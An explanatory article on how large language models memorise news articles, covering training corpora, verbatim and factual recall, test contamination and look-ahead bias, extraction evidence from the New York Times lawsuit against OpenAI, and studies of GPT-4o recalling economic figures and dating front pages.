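# Memorisation of news by large language models, and why it undermines tests that use older articles

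## How news articles enter a model, and what the model can keep of them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers build these models from enormous collections of text, mostly from the web, that include many millions of news articles. A finished model can repeat parts of those articles, including exact passages, figures from headlines and how a story later turned out.

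Researchers in finance, political science and computer science test models by having them summarise, classify or forecast from old news articles, because these are plentiful and the right answers already exist. If the articles, or reports of their consequences, were in the model's training text, a good score may come from memory.

### How training works

A language model learns from a body of text called its training corpus. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to give that token a slightly higher probability. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

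Suppose the corpus contains this sentence from an invented article of October 2019: "Halvick Pumps cut its profit forecast to £31 million." A model can learn to predict "million" from thousands of other sentences about company profits, but it can predict "31" only by storing something about Halvick. Training reinforces both kinds of learning in the same way, because both reduce the prediction error.

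A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. Developers usually publish a date, called the stated cutoff, which can differ from the effective cutoff found by testing the model. In what follows, an older article is one published before the training cutoff of the model under test. The Halvick story is therefore an older article for every current model, but it would not have been for a model whose data ended in September 2019.

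### From news site to training corpus

Much of the news in training data comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that has copied web pages in bulk since 2008 and gives the archive away. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains that developers generally use a filtered version, because the raw crawl is full of duplicate pages, leftover page code and material such as hate speech. Mozilla's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of the text generators it studied were trained on Common Crawl data. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed in the copyright litigation that includes The New York Times's suit, states that the company used a filtered version of Common Crawl and that some of those pages contained news articles. It adds that OpenAI also built its own datasets from other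 websites, some of which included news.

Common Crawl also keeps a separate news archive, CC-News. Its crawler watches the feeds and sitemaps that news sites publish for machines, then downloads and stores each new page. Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev (2026), in *Infini-News*, processed the whole archive from August 2016 to April 2026 and counted 1.357 billion articles, about 1.19 trillion tokens. The makers of the large commercial models do not publish their corpora, so this count measures only what was available to them.

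A stored web page is mostly code. Before training, scripts extract the readable text and discard the rest. OpenAI acknowledged that this step may remove some titles and bylines, so a model can learn from a story without learning who wrote it.

Many news sites send the full article to the browser and only then run the code that checks for a subscription, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, which reported an investigation by the journalist Alex Reisner. Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it keeps the full text. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, reported that Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denies that the crawler goes behind paywalls.

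Publishers have begun to opt out of crawling. Tobitt counted more than 900 news websites under a single entry in Common Crawl's opt-out registry, and the monthly volume of CC-News has fallen since 2023. But opting out mostly affects later crawls. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* that Common Crawl applies a site's instructions as they stand on the day of the crawl. A newspaper that blocked crawlers in 2023 did not remove the copies already made of its 2019 articles.

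### Why one story appears many times

Many newspapers print versions of the same article. Agencies such as the Associated Press send their stories to member papers, syndicates sell columns to subscribers, and local editors cut the text to fit, as *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) describes for American newspapers. The resulting versions differ by a missing paragraph or a changed first line.

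Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how often outlets carried near-copies of the same article, using 200,000 English articles from CC-News dated 2017 to 2019. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. Most groups of copies spanned two outlets, but 165 spanned eleven to fifty. The true share is higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the corpus and many articles' copies were outside it. The researchers also sorted 150 of the matched pairs by cause, using labels drafted by an AI assistant: 52 were agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Another 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate, such as login pages.

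Crawlers also create copies by visiting the same page again. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state-owned or state-backed media from FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl. Excluding repeats across crawls, there were 58 million.

Developers try to remove duplicate articles from training data, but they only partly succeed. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) found that 13.63% of the articles in RealNews, a corpus of 31 million news articles, were near-duplicates, compared with 3.04% in C4, a general web corpus. The makers of RealNews had already dropped any article with the same first 100 characters as another. Deduplication tools can also miss rewritten articles. When Metales and colleagues had three language models reword 200 articles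 while keeping every fact, their detector matched none of the rewrites to the originals. Deduplication can therefore reduce how often a story's wording is repeated in the training data without removing rewritten versions that contain the same facts.

### Wording, facts and aftermath

A model may keep three different things from the news, and it acquires them in different ways.

Verbatim memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a passage of its training text word for word, or nearly so. Regurgitation is the appearance of such a passage in the model's output. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, distinguish the two because memorisation happens during training, and a model can contain a passage even if no user ever extracts it. They also stress that much of what a model learns is generalisation that does not come from any one document.

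Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, found a way to measure how much a model owes to one particular document. They trained 400 small models for each of three corpora, each model on a random quarter of the documents. For any document x, some models had x in their training data and others did not, and the measure is the gap between the two groups:

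mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x)

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly. In RealNews, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, so training on it raised the models' accuracy on it by 28 percentage points. An automatically written notice about stock options scored only 0.04, because models can learn almost as well from hundreds of near-identical notices. In general, reports of specific events scored fairly high and heavily duplicated text scored low. The researchers passed over the same data 60 times, far more often than developers of large models do, so the scores exaggerate the effect for those models, but the comparison between documents is still useful. A model may still be able to reproduce a low-scoring text, because the score measures only how much that particular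 copy helped.

Factual recall is the production of a specific detail, such as a date, name or figure, that the model learned in training and that the prompt does not contain. Facts need no particular wording, so they can come from any coverage. The Halvick forecast of £31 million would appear in rival papers, in the company's own announcement and perhaps in an encyclopedia entry. Repetition helps. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), a study of the open model OLMo, found that the frequency of a fact in the corpus strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula:

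quality of recall = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in the model, S is a proxy for how often the topic occurs in training text, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Across 16 models and 24 topics, the formula accounted for 60% of the variation. The test asked for scholarly references, so applying the formula to news is an inference. If it does hold for news, a large model should recall a great deal about a scandal at a famous bank, and a small model should recall very little about Halvick.

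Fan and colleagues tested the effect of removing news sites from training data. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on web text without sites that had opted out of crawling, and then on the same text with 1,158 news publishers also removed, which cut about 4% more of the tokens. The average score on ten general benchmarks was 42.8 before this second cut and 42.6 after it. The models also did no worse on questions about changing facts or political claims, where news ought to matter most. The researchers attribute this to republication and other sources. Some text from The New York Times remained even in the corpus that excluded its website, largely because other sites had reprinted it.

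Questions on fine details from New York Times articles gave a slightly different result. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 27.5% without the opted-out sites and 27.3% without the news publishers as well. Fan and colleagues interpret this as a loss of knowledge specific to the articles. However, the gap is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 questions, and models this small recall little anyway. The broader finding, that a model can learn the facts in an article that was never in its corpus, looks safer.

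Outcome knowledge is what a model knows about events that followed an article's publication. It comes entirely from later text, so a model can have it without having been trained on the article, as long as its training corpus extends past the event.

### One article, four tasks

The Halvick article appeared on the evening of 15 October 2019, after the stock market had closed. It reported that the pump maker had cut its forecast from £48 million to £31 million, and it named the chief executive, the finance director and an outside analyst. The chief executive called the delayed orders behind the cut "temporary". The next day the shares fell 24%, and the following summer a rival bought the company cheaply. A researcher now gives the article to a model whose training data runs to 2025 and sets it four tasks.

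Counting the named people is the safest task. All three names are in the text, and nothing the model might have stored about Halvick makes them easier to count. Memory could help only if the corpus contained the test's answer key.

A summary also draws on the supplied text, but memory can still affect it. The model may have seen a published summary of the same story. If its training data includes later coverage that dwelt on the delayed orders, it may put them first, and a grader may take this for good news judgement. The model may also include the takeover, and the grader may mark it as an error.

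Later knowledge is harder to keep out of tone scores. A reader in October 2019 might have called the article mildly negative, given the chief executive's reassurance. A model that associates Halvick with collapse may call the same article very negative. If the researcher then tests whether tone scores predict share prices, they will seem to, because the later price fall influenced the score. This distortion is called look-ahead bias, and it occurs when a model asked to judge as of a past date uses later information.

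The next day's share price was also reported in the news. Dozens of articles in the corpus may contain the 24% fall, and even a vague association with bad news is enough for a model to answer "down". A correct answer is therefore almost no evidence of forecasting ability. There is a formal test for which tasks memory can affect, but the Halvick case already suggests that it depends on how much of the answer lies outside the text the model is given.

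### Unseen test data

Machine learning models are normally tested on held-out data, which researchers keep out of training. A test is contaminated when its material or answers appear in the training corpus. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) notes that keeping test and training data separate used to be easy but became very difficult once developers began to train on the web at large. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) compiles 566 reports on contamination. The affected tests include XSum and Gigaword, both used for summarising news, and AG News, used for sorting it by topic. A test is listed if any part of it is contaminated, so a listing doesn't show how serious the contamination is.

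Setting aside a random sample of articles for testing is a poor safeguard because news articles are so often copied. In RealNews, Lee and colleagues found that 14.35% of the validation articles had a near-duplicate in the training portion. The usual remedy is to draw test items from a held-out period, a span of time from which no text entered the corpus. This still needs care because, as Deng and colleagues warn, new texts can repeat old ones.

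Researchers have several other tools, and one further hazard to watch for:

- A before-and-after comparison scores one model on the same task with articles from before and after its training cutoff, for example profit warnings from 2019 and from last month.
- Masking removes names, dates or numbers, so that Halvick Pumps becomes "Company A" and the model, ideally, cannot recognise the event.
- A point-in-time model has learned only from text available up to a chosen date, such as the day before the Halvick warning.
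- Membership inference covers statistical tests of whether a given text was in a model's corpus. A negative result for the Halvick article would say nothing about the other reports of the same fall in the shares.
- Retrieval leakage is the hazard: answers reach the model during the test itself, through web search or supplied documents. OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to browse the web in early 2023, and a training cutoff offers no protection against a search.

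Old news can also make a model look worse than it is. For years researchers compared language models on the One Billion Word Benchmark, a set of single sentences from news collected in 2011. They usually measured perplexity, which is e raised to the model's average prediction error; a perplexity of 50 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021), in *No News is Good News*, trained three otherwise identical models on Common Crawl pages from 2013, 2016 and 2020 respectively. The later the pages, the worse the model did on the 2011 sentences. They argued that such a test penalises a model for learning about the more recent world. Similarly, a model trained mostly on recent text would predict the wrong name after "Halvick's chief executive" in an older article.

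The models were tiny by present standards, with 128 million parameters each, and the experiment could not separate changes in the world from changes in the kinds of website that Common Crawl visited. It also does not establish how large the penalty would be for a current model, whose corpus holds text from many years at once.

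## Attempts to make chatbots reproduce news articles

Because nobody can look up an article in a model's parameters, researchers usually test for memorisation by prompting the model to write a passage and comparing the result with the original. For news, most of this evidence comes from one group of lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023, other publishers brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now hears them together. Both sides have hired experts to run extraction experiments, so the largest studies come from people working for a party with a stake in the result.

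### Exhibit J

In Exhibit J of its complaint, The New York Times (2023) listed one hundred examples of articles that it said GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had memorised. The newspaper's team gave GPT-4 the first part of each article and printed the model's continuation beside the real one, with the matching words in red.

Some prompts were several paragraphs long, but others were very short. GPT-4 received only the first 21 words of a 2020 report that a Russian military unit had offered Taliban-linked militants bounties for killing coalition troops. Its continuation of about 180 words matched the published text except for one missing "that". Seven words from the start of a story about Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, produced a continuation several paragraphs long.

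Other continuations departed from the original text. When continuing an article investigating New York's taxi trade, GPT-4 left out a sentence about the $855 million the city had made from taxi permits, then returned to the original wording. Its continuation of an article on Asian giant hornets matched the Times for several paragraphs, up to the words "On a cold morning in early December". It then described a meeting of scientists, while the article describes a man finding a dead hornet on his porch.

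GPT-4 could not have matched 150 consecutive words of someone else's report by chance, so it must have stored them. Its continuation of the taxi article also stated that more than 950 drivers had filed for bankruptcy, a figure that was not in the prompt. A researcher who gave GPT-4 the top half of that article and asked it to estimate the number would have been testing its memory.

Exhibit J is much weaker as evidence of how often this happens, because the Times, in describing its method, did not say how many articles its team tried without success or how many attempts it made per article. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, and to let its lawyers question the consultant who had worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

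### Exhibit J's articles against ordinary ones

A year after the complaint, *Exploring Memorization and Copyright Violation in Frontier LLMs* (Freeman, Rippe et al., 2024) added the control that Exhibit J lacks. The study used three sets of Times articles: 99 from Exhibit J, 100 others published by 27 December 2022, and a control group of 90 published from 5 July 2024 onwards, after the training of every model tested had ended. No model could have memorised the control articles, so any overlap with them comes from names, stock phrases and luck.

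The researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They asked for each article in three ways, one of which supplied the article's first 25 to 400 tokens. They measured overlap in five ways, mainly by the longest unbroken run of characters that the output shares with the article. For example, if a report on Halvick Pumps contains "The shares fell 24% on Wednesday" and the model writes "The shares dropped 24% on Wednesday", the longest unbroken run is " 24% on Wednesday", which is 17 characters including spaces. A looser measure, the longest common subsequence, allows gaps and would count 29 characters. It can give high scores to two long texts that have little in common, because some letters will always fall in the same order.

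These are the results for GPT-4 with the most effective of the three requests:

| Set of Times articles | Average longest shared run | Requests that GPT-4 refused or a filter blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 99 from Exhibit J | 69.5 characters | 69% |
| 100 other older articles | 30.9 characters | 4% |
| 90 published after training | 26.9 characters | 0% |

Twenty-seven characters is about five words, roughly what a model produces with no memory of the article. The ordinary older articles scored only four characters higher, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's versions of them were also no closer in meaning to the originals than its versions of articles it had never seen. The researchers chose the 100 articles because they were old enough to be in the training corpora, but could not check whether they were actually included.

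Exhibit J's articles stood out, with matches of about twelve words, but the researchers could not reproduce matches as long as the roughly 2,000 characters that the Times had reported. They suggested that OpenAI might have changed the model since, that the Times might have used instructions it did not publish, or that randomness in the model's choice of words might explain the difference.

### What refusals and filters hide

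Many of these requests fail to produce an article. Developers train their chatbots to decline requests for copyrighted text, and some also run a filter, a separate program that blocks replies that match protected material. Freeman and colleagues inferred that OpenAI used such a filter from the speed of the replies and a flag in the data returned with them. The filter missed some texts, letting through a Times article on Israel's Covid vaccinations while blocking passages from a documentary film.

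The researchers left refused and blocked requests out of their averages. For GPT-4, that removed more than two-thirds of the Exhibit J articles, so the average overlap of 69.5 characters comes from only about 30 of the 99. The missing articles are probably those that GPT-4 had memorised best, since a filter that looks for matching text blocks only output that matches. The true average for all 99 is therefore likely to be higher.

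A refusal, by contrast, is weak evidence of whether a model has memorised an article. With the simplest prompt, Anthropic's Claude Opus refused, or a filter blocked, 66% of requests for articles published after its training, which it could not have memorised.

Filters also complicate the comparison between developers. OpenAI's models reproduced less than those of the other three companies, and Claude Opus's output overlapped more with ordinary older articles than GPT-4's did at its peak. Freeman and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's aggressive filtering after the lawsuit. If they are right, the ranking reflects how much memorised text each company's filters let through, and GPT-4 may have memorised as much as the other companies' models or more.

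The effect of model size is easier to believe. Overlap with Exhibit J's articles rose steeply in models with more than 100 billion parameters. It rose gently for ordinary older articles and stayed flat for the control articles, as one would expect if larger models memorise more. But some of the smaller models did not understand the request and answered with a remark such as "Yes, I'm ready", so part of their low score reflects poor instruction-following rather than how much text they had memorised. Overlap peaked when the researchers gave the models around 150 tokens of an article, and declined when they gave more.

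### Why the articles in Exhibit J are unusual

The gap between 69.5 and 30.9 characters measures how selective Exhibit J is. The Times needed to persuade a court, so it had good reason to print the most striking examples. Those already described concern a secret bounty programme, a financial scandal in the taxi trade, "murder hornets" and a company that could identify strangers from photographs. Other sites quoted, reprinted and argued over stories like these. Freeman and colleagues concluded that frequently republished articles are much more likely to be memorised, and experiments on models with known training data also show that repetition increases memorisation.

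The New York Times' *Redlined Third Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the defendants gave the newspaper's content particular emphasis when they built their models. If so, the models would have memorised the Times better than most other newspapers, and tests using its articles would overstate how well they memorised a regional daily. OpenAI denies targeting any category of content, including news.

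A research test set of several thousand news articles is very different from Exhibit J, because most of its items are routine reports of company results, council meetings and football matches. For such articles, the 2024 study recovered almost no wording from GPT-4 and small amounts from the largest models of other developers.

The models in that study are no longer current, and the bigger measurements made since then come from the lawsuit.

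### OpenAI's figures

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the judge, Sidney Stein, to decide the case without a trial. In its brief, OpenAI described four investigations, three by its own expert and one by the publishers' experts. The figures below are OpenAI's account of all four.

| Investigation | Who ran it | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Search of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim cases |
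| More than 68,000 outputs from prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles | OpenAI's expert | No cases |
| More than 9,400 prompts aimed at 19 articles, one from each outlet | OpenAI's expert | On average, 2.3% of the articles' text |
| More than 250 million prompts, some to models that OpenAI has not released | Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis | Partial text from under 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

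OpenAI's chat-log figure of 0.00012% is about one case in 830,000 conversations. OpenAI states that the publishers' experts ran their own searches of the logs and found lower rates, between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest passages it cites from these searches had 29 and 43 words. The two sides' opening reports together listed 68 alleged cases in 108 million conversations. Since both sides found very low rates, it seems safe to accept that ChatGPT's users very rarely received long passages from these publishers' articles.

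The experiment that recovered none of 710 articles is less conclusive than it appears. The publishers claim 10.8 million works, but their own experts contend that the companies trained on only 6.3 million of them, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). If OpenAI's expert drew from the full list, about four in ten of his articles may never have been in the training corpus. A sample of 710 could also miss many recoverable articles. If 0.42% of the works were recoverable, or about 45,000 articles, a random sample of this size would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. OpenAI also describes the prompts only as being "about" the articles, which may be a much weaker cue than the opening sentences that GPT-4 received for Exhibit J.

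OpenAI calls the prompts in the 19-article experiment "adversarial", meaning that its expert designed them to draw the text out. He used nearly 500 for each article. The 2.3% figure is an average, so it could mean that the chatbot reproduced a sentence or so of every article, or that it reproduced 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. The difference matters for tests that use these articles, because in the second case the contamination would be severe but confined to a few items. Only one of the 19 articles came from the Times, although it owns more than half of the works in the case.

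The 250 million prompts are the most informative of the four attempts, because the people who wrote them wanted to extract as much text as they could and had access to settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. That they got text from so few works is good evidence that GPT models cannot recite most of these articles on request. The number they can recite may still be large, since just under 2.6% of 10.8 million works would be about 280,000 articles. Spread evenly, the prompts would also come to only about 23 per article, far fewer than OpenAI's expert used on each of his 19.

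These percentages are lower because most of the works are old. OpenAI says that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before November 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. The publishers' list includes sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Few websites would have copied such items, so they would appear rarely, if at all, in a model's training data. Researchers who test models on news mostly use articles from the web era, which other outlets reprint within hours. Neither list represents these test sets well, since the articles in Exhibit J are too famous and many on the publishers' full list are too obscure. The share of ordinary web-era articles that a model can partly recite probably lies between the figures for the two lists, but neither side has published it.

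### The publishers' account and the dispute over the logs

The publishers emphasise regurgitation less than one might expect from Exhibit J. According to PPC Land, their 92-page brief concentrates on the copying that took place before any chatbot answered a question. They identify articles in the companies' training data by matching text. The Times and the Daily News group, for example, count an article as copied only if 80% of its three-word sequences appear in the companies' version and the two share a run of 16 words. Such matches are evidence that the articles entered the training data, but they do not show how much the models memorised. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), a summary of the publishers' October reply, also lists arguments about the purpose and extent of the copying but no rival count of outputs.

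The publishers pressed their claims about chatbot outputs only against Microsoft. They told the court that the issue was not ready for decision against OpenAI because they were waiting for a ruling on their request for sanctions over the chat logs.

In that request, filed in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) argue that OpenAI spoiled the sample of 20 million conversations. They make four main complaints:

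- **Size.** They had asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that a sample of that size would cost too much to prepare, although, according to the publishers, it already held 78 million conversations with personal details removed.
- **Deletion.** OpenAI went on deleting conversations after the Times sued, and even after a court order of May 2025 to keep them. The publishers put the losses in the billions, including chats that users had deleted or held in a temporary mode.
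- **Substitution.** OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted them, and a further 731,402 because of a processing error.
- **Redaction.** The version that OpenAI delivered in December 2025 contained 19 billion redactions, more than a thousand per conversation. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version the following month.

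OpenAI had resisted handing over any of the logs, arguing that they were its users' private conversations. It told the court that the 78 million logs came from the same body of data as the sample and so added nothing new.

The complaints about size and substitution probably matter little. With only 24 cases in 20 million conversations, the relative sampling error is large, but no plausible correction makes regurgitation common. If replacements made up a tenth of the sample, and the conversations they replaced had contained cases at ten times the rate of the rest, the overall rate would roughly double, to about one in 440,000. The effect of deletion is harder to assess because nobody can now examine the missing chats. People who use a chatbot to get around a paywall might well prefer the temporary mode, but that is a guess.

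Redaction could matter more, because in a search for identical wording a match ends wherever a mark has replaced a name or number, and news articles are full of both. The count therefore depends on how many marks remained in the version the experts searched.

The publishers also complain that the substitutions left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had fetched pages from the web. These conversations matter to the copyright claim, but studies of memorisation should exclude them as retrieval leakage. OpenAI accuses the publishers of confusing retrieval with memorisation, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, also distinguished them, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages probably was not, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20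 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to declare that the logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation. Such a declaration would be a penalty for withholding evidence, not a measurement of regurgitation. The sanctions request was still pending in September. By 11 November, Judge Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties but had not yet ruled on whether the training was lawful, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

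### Why rare regurgitation does not mean little memory

The chat logs answer a question about use. To get from there to what a model has stored, one has to allow for everything that stands between a stored passage and a user's screen. A simple formula helps:

rate of regurgitation = a × m × p

Here a is the share of conversations in which a user's request could draw out a passage from one of the articles, m is the share of those passages that the model has memorised, and p is the share of memorised passages that reach the user despite refusals, filters and chance.

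Most people use ChatGPT for other things, such as computer code or explanations of science, so a must be very small. OpenAI itself argues that people do not go to ChatGPT for copies of old news. Suppose that a is one in 10,000. If the model has memorised 20% of the passages and 6% of those get through, the rate is 1.2 in a million, which is what OpenAI's expert found. If the model has memorised only 1.2% and all of those get through, the rate is the same. These inputs are invented, but they show that m could be small or large, because the logs give only the product of the three numbers.

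Chance lowers p even without a filter, because chatbots normally choose each token with some randomness. Suppose a model knows a passage of 60 tokens (about 45 words) so well that it gives the correct next token a probability of 95% at every step. The probability of getting all 60 right is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the passage would appear word for word about once in 22 attempts. The other attempts would contain small changes, like those in the taxi article, and a strict search for identical text might miss some of them.

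A long passage that matches a news article is strong evidence of memorisation if the user did not supply the text and the chatbot did not fetch it. Failing to obtain such a passage is only weak evidence that the chatbot has not memorised the article, though it becomes stronger as testers make more attempts and try harder. This is why the publishers' 250 million prompts are more informative than 20 million ordinary chats.

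The published counts don't establish how much text current models would reproduce. If the log sample covers only the dates the publishers first requested, it contains nothing from after November 2024. Newer models may have memorised more text if they are larger, but newer safeguards may stop them from reproducing as much of it.

The evidence suggests that a model is unlikely to have memorised a typical news report word for word, so a test that depends on exact sentences, such as filling in a missing phrase, is most at risk when it uses famous or widely reprinted stories. A chatbot's failure to continue an article does not show that the article is safe to use in a test. The failure may be due to a filter, a refusal or an unlucky choice of words, and a model that cannot reproduce the wording may still have learned the facts.

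## Asking models for the dates, figures and outcomes behind the news

A model's memory for facts is easier to test than its memory for wording. The tester asks for a detail missing from the prompt, such as the unemployment rate in a past month or whether a share price rose on a certain day, and checks the answer against the record. Because the answer is a number or a single word, copyright filters and refusals interfere much less than they do with requests for whole articles. If the details are hard to guess, a long run of right answers is strong evidence of factual recall.

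### Economic figures and share prices

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023. Their basic prompt gave only the name of a statistic and a date, and asked for a best estimate and a confidence score from 0 to 100. The questions covered January 1990 to September 2023, plus a control period from October 2023 to February 2025 that the model could not have memorised. For the control questions, the researchers told GPT-4o that its training data ran to the end of 2025, presumably to discourage it from declining to answer.

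| What GPT-4o had to recall | Average error before the cutoff | Average error after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| US inflation | 0.04 points | 0.38 points |
| US GDP growth | 0.15 points | 0.95 points |
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average, daily close | 0.53% | 13.01% |
| Nasdaq Composite, daily close | 1.80% | 20.48% |

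The unemployment rate changes slowly, so anyone who guessed about 4% for every month of 2024 would have come close. A model could therefore reach an average error of 0.26 points without memory, but not 0.03. The official rate has one decimal place, so a wrong answer normally misses by at least 0.1, and GPT-4o must have given the exact figure for about 70% of months or more. The control period is short, at 17 months for unemployment and inflation and six quarters for GDP, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap on every row.

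The size of the errors exaggerates the contrast between the periods before and after the cutoff for the stock indices. Share prices rose strongly during the control period, and nearly all of GPT-4o's answers were too low, as one would expect from a model that repeats levels from the end of its training data. The direction of daily changes is a fairer measure. GPT-4o's figures for the S&P 500 moved in the right direction from one day to the next on 81% of days before the cutoff and 46% after it.

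The researchers also ran a version that gave the model the previous two days' closing values. The average error for the S&P 500 after the cutoff then fell to 0.64%, close to the 0.50% before it, because yesterday's close is a good guess at today's. But the model still predicted the direction correctly on 81% of days before the cutoff and only 54% after, so a tester who looked only at the errors would have missed most of the difference.

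Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, showed the same pattern with larger errors, which were 2.0% to 4.5% on the three indices before its cutoff and 14% to 18% after it.

News also reports how markets react to events. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about January 2022 to June 2023. The models scored 85% on share prices, with full marks for an answer within 1% and half marks for one within 3%. They scored 90% on which shares had done best on a given date, and higher still on how a company's shares had responded to an announcement. The last result is the most worrying for tests that use news, because forecasting studies ask models to predict these same outcomes. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since the reaction to an announcement is often easier to guess than an exact price.

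### Dating undated front pages

For their most relevant test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues collected 90,123 front-page headlines from The Wall Street Journal, dated January 1990 to February 2025, or about nine for each day. They gave GPT-4o each day's headlines and content without the date and asked when the items had appeared.

| GPT-4o's answer | Front pages before the cutoff | Front pages after the cutoff |
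|---|---|---|
| Right year | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Right month and year | 90.4% | 20.7% |
| Exact date | 47.0% | 7.9% |
| Average distance from the true date | 9.5 days | 414.5 days |

This test measures inference as well as recall, because the prompt contains clues. A front page about an election result or a quarterly earnings season narrows the date for any informed reader. With such clues, GPT-4o gave the exact date 7.9% of the time in the control period after its cutoff, whereas random guessing among that period's roughly 350 publication days would be right about 0.3% of the time.

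Clues in the headlines can help a model date other kinds of news even more. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a month's headlines about a single named company, it identified the month and year in 77% of cases before the cutoff and 58% after. The later figure comes from only 152 cases, but it suggests that a correct date does not always come from memory. The evidence of memory is the gap between the two periods, which is very wide for the front pages.

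The test cannot distinguish a model that memorised the front page from one that learned the dates of the events elsewhere. This matters little for look-ahead bias, because a model that can date an article can also connect it with what happened next. The researchers tested this by asking GPT-4o to date each front page and then give the S&P 500's closing level on the next trading day. They report average errors of 0.01% before the cutoff and 0.22% after. These figures are almost certainly fractions mislabelled as percentages, meaning 1% and 22%, because a model that misdated the later front pages by more than a year is unlikely to have come within 0.22% of the index. Even with an average error of 1%, GPT-4o gave fairly accurate closing levels from undated front pages published before the cutoff.

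### Recent and prominent items

GPT-4o recalled recent statistics better than old ones. Its error on the monthly change in American payrolls averaged 66% over the whole period from 1990, but rounded to zero for the last ten years before the cutoff. Its error on the S&P 500 was steadily lower for later periods. When the prompts also told the model to ignore later events, that error averaged 1.39% for the 1990s, 0.67% for 2000 to 2008, 0.05% for 2009 to 2015 and 0.03% from 2016 to the cutoff.

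GPT-4o also recalled share prices better for large companies than for small ones. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sorted American shares into five groups by market value and asked for month-end prices. The error averaged 24.7% for the smallest companies and 11.3% for the largest, and the model declined to answer about 36% of the questions on the smallest, compared with 19% on the largest. Over the last ten years before the cutoff, the average error was 15.2% for the smallest and 3.2% for the largest.

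*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (2025) reports a similar result for companies' financial details. For GPT-4o, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a company's market value multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5. The odds were also higher for companies that drew more attention from small investors. The press writes far more about large companies, so memorisation will affect a test set of famous companies more than one of little-known firms.

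Some of the most famous companies seem to be exceptions to the rule. GPT-4o missed Apple's month-end price by 36% on average and Meta's by only 0.4%. Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest that the corpus has less data on older prices, and Apple's series starts in 1990 while Meta's starts in 2012. Stock splits are another possible cause. When a company splits its shares, financial websites restate its old prices on the new scale. Apple split its shares several times in the period and Meta never did. GPT-4o's prices for Apple were mostly too low, as they would be if it had learned the restated ones.

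Official statistics also exist in several versions. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, confirmed that models recall some recent statistics precisely and older ones less well. It found that models blend the first published figure with later revisions, and one period's figure with those of the periods before and after. A model may therefore score low on a recall test because it has memorised a different version of the answer. The blending is also a form of look-ahead bias, because a revised figure contains information that nobody had when the first one was published.

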